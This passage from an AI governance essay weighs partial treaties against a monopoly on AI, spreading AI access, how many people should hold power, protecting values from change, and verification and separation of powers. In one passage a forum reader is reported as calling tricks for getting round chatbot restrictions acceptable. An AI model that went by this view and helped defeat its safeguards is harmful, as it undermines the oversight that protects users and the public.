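*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. For AI, this could mean a treaty that limits the largest training runs and lets inspectors count chips, but lets each country keep its own AI. The nuclear precedent for partial measures is mixed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the view that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each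 other. Several countries also used peaceful nuclear assistance to develop bombs, and uranium turned out to be more common than planners in 1946 had believed. A treaty based on scarce chips could have the same problem if more countries learned to make them.

### Spreading AI widely

The opposite remedy is to give powerful AI to as many people as possible. Two readers debating gradual disempowerment online disagreed about whether this would work. One now judges policies only by whether they spread power. He used to ask whether they slow the AI race, but he expects it to be fast whatever anyone does. By his new standard, chip exports, stolen models and tricks for getting round a chatbot's restrictions are not bad. He thinks the harmful policies are those that help the rich and powerful prevent such things and bind AI more closely to their own interests. He argued that if everyone gained "+50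 points" from AI, people could more easily act together against anyone who tried to dominate them.

The other reader did not see how this could last. Power is already unequal, and with superintelligence even someone who owned a tiny part of the solar system could have absolute power over the AI systems or simulated people created there. He would rather pause AI for a long time to work out how to stop power from corrupting people, though he said this was unlikely to work.

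AI reduces the relative advantage of the powerful if it adds the same amount to everyone's power, but not if it multiplies everyone's power by the same factor. Suppose a company has 100 points of power and a citizen has 10. If each gains 50 points, the company goes from being ten times as powerful as the citizen to two and a half times. If AI instead makes each of them six times as powerful, the company has 600 points and the citizen 60, so the ratio is still ten to one. A free chatbot for everyone is closer to the first case. AI that does more for whoever can buy more computing power is closer to the second, even if everyone has the same model.

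Wide access to AI also adds competitors, which usually makes a race more dangerous. A treaty among a thousand developers would be harder to verify than one among five, and more people could use AI to design a biological weapon. Spreading access to finished AI systems while limiting who can train more powerful ones would avoid some of these problems, but whoever set the limits would have a lot of power.

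### How many people should hold power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many people with different values should shape the future, if the only aim is for it to go as well as possible. The estimate is between 10,000 and one million people.

One argument for a larger group is that valuable moral views may be rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 has an important moral insight and will devote their resources to it, while one in a million would ruin the future for everyone if they could. Both rates are within the essay's guessed ranges. The table shows how likely a randomly chosen group is to include at least one of each.

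| People holding power | Someone with the insight | Someone who would ruin everything |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

A larger group can also pay for things that each member cares about only a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of reducing poverty in distant countries. If each powerful person values a dollar spent on this a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves, a deal in which everyone contributes benefits them only if there are more than 1,000 of them. A junta of 25 would not make that deal, even if all its members had the same mild wish to help.

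Giving power to a small group does not necessarily make the outcome worse on average. If 10 percent of people hold the best moral view, a randomly chosen dictator has a 10 percent chance of holding it and devoting all resources to it. In a very large group, the view's supporters would reliably control about 10 percent of resources. The average value is the same in both cases if twice the resources do twice the good. But if each additional resource does less good, so that the value achieved is the square root of the share of resources, the large group achieves about 0.32 (√0.1) while the dictator still averages 0.1.

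Despite these benefits, people with different values are more likely to fight and find it harder to agree, which is how a race begins. The danger from a single destructive person depends on whether that person could ruin everything without being stopped, which the essay describes as unlikely. The essay also assumes that powerful people differ as much as randomly chosen ones. The members of a junta are usually much more alike, so 25 of them might bring little more diversity than one. All the rates are guesses, and according to the essay, the best number is probably higher than the models suggest. The models are better evidence against rule by a few dozen people than for any particular number.

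### Protecting values without freezing them

Developers could try to protect human values from machine-made culture by fixing those values in AI systems. If they had done this in 1700, the systems might still be defending slavery. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral views. Most of these views will be mistaken, but a few, like those of the first abolitionists, may later count as moral progress. An AI system that enforced the majority's values would have no way to distinguish early abolitionists from people whose unusual views were mistaken.

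Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* recommends having as many different AI models as possible, including specialised systems that follow the ethics of a profession. An AI surgeon, for example, would be bound by medical ethics. An error in one model would then not be shared by all of them. But if none of the models is fixed, a culture shaped by machines can change them all.

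Constitutions deal with this problem by making amendment hard but not impossible. A country could require two referendums ten years apart before anyone changed the basic values of its public AI systems. This would block changes driven by a passing fashion or a single propaganda campaign, but not those that reflected a lasting shift in what people believed. It would also keep a mistake in force for at least ten years after most people had recognised it.

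### Measures that might help with several forms

Better verification would reduce the conflict between ending a race and spreading power, because an authority needs less control when violations are easier to detect. Baruch wanted the Authority to own dangerous plants partly because inspectors would have struggled to tell peaceful plants from military ones. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its soil for decades, but satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling eventually let other countries watch its nuclear activities from a distance.

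*Human empowerment in an AI society* suggests privacy-preserving monitoring for AI and hardware that helps ensure compliance. For example, a chip might confirm that a company had kept its training runs below an agreed limit without revealing what it was training. The essay also warns that AI could defeat the methods that now make agreements enforceable. Even perfect detection would not settle who punishes a great power that breaks an agreement, the question that divided Baruch and Gromyko.

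Separation of powers could make such an authority safer. Suppose that it can act only if three of five independent bodies agree, and that a would-be ruler has a 10 percent chance of capturing each one. His chance of capturing at least three is about 0.9 percent. But if all five rely on the same AI model, and he has a 10 percent chance of corrupting it and thereby capturing them all, his chance rises to about 10 percent. The bodies would need AI from different suppliers, and staff able to work without it. Requiring more of them to agree would make capture harder, but if all five had to agree, any one of them could block a decision.

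Sahoo proposes barriers between areas of society, such as limits on corporate political speech, to make it harder for companies made rich by AI to buy political influence. He also wants protected budgets for institutions that prevent long-term problems, and some important decisions reserved for human deliberation, even though it is slower. These barriers would slow a spiral that moves from the economy into politics. They would also put a country at a disadvantage against rivals that let AI decide, so they would be easier to keep if an agreement bound the rivals too.

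Tools for making collective decisions might help people find such an agreement. Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests could solve many oversight problems. A nurse's system could read a 2,000-page bill, tell her which clauses affect her hospital, and look for a compromise with the systems of people who disagree with her. Legislators would find it harder to hide a transfer of power in the details, and large groups could negotiate over issues that only small groups can settle today.

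The nurse would need a representative she could trust. If one company supplied everyone's representative, a small bias could move millions of people in the same direction, and each would think they had been well advised. Independent testing and a choice of suppliers would reduce that danger. She would also have to keep some interest in politics herself, because a representative that learned her views once and never asked again would go on defending her old views after she had changed her mind.
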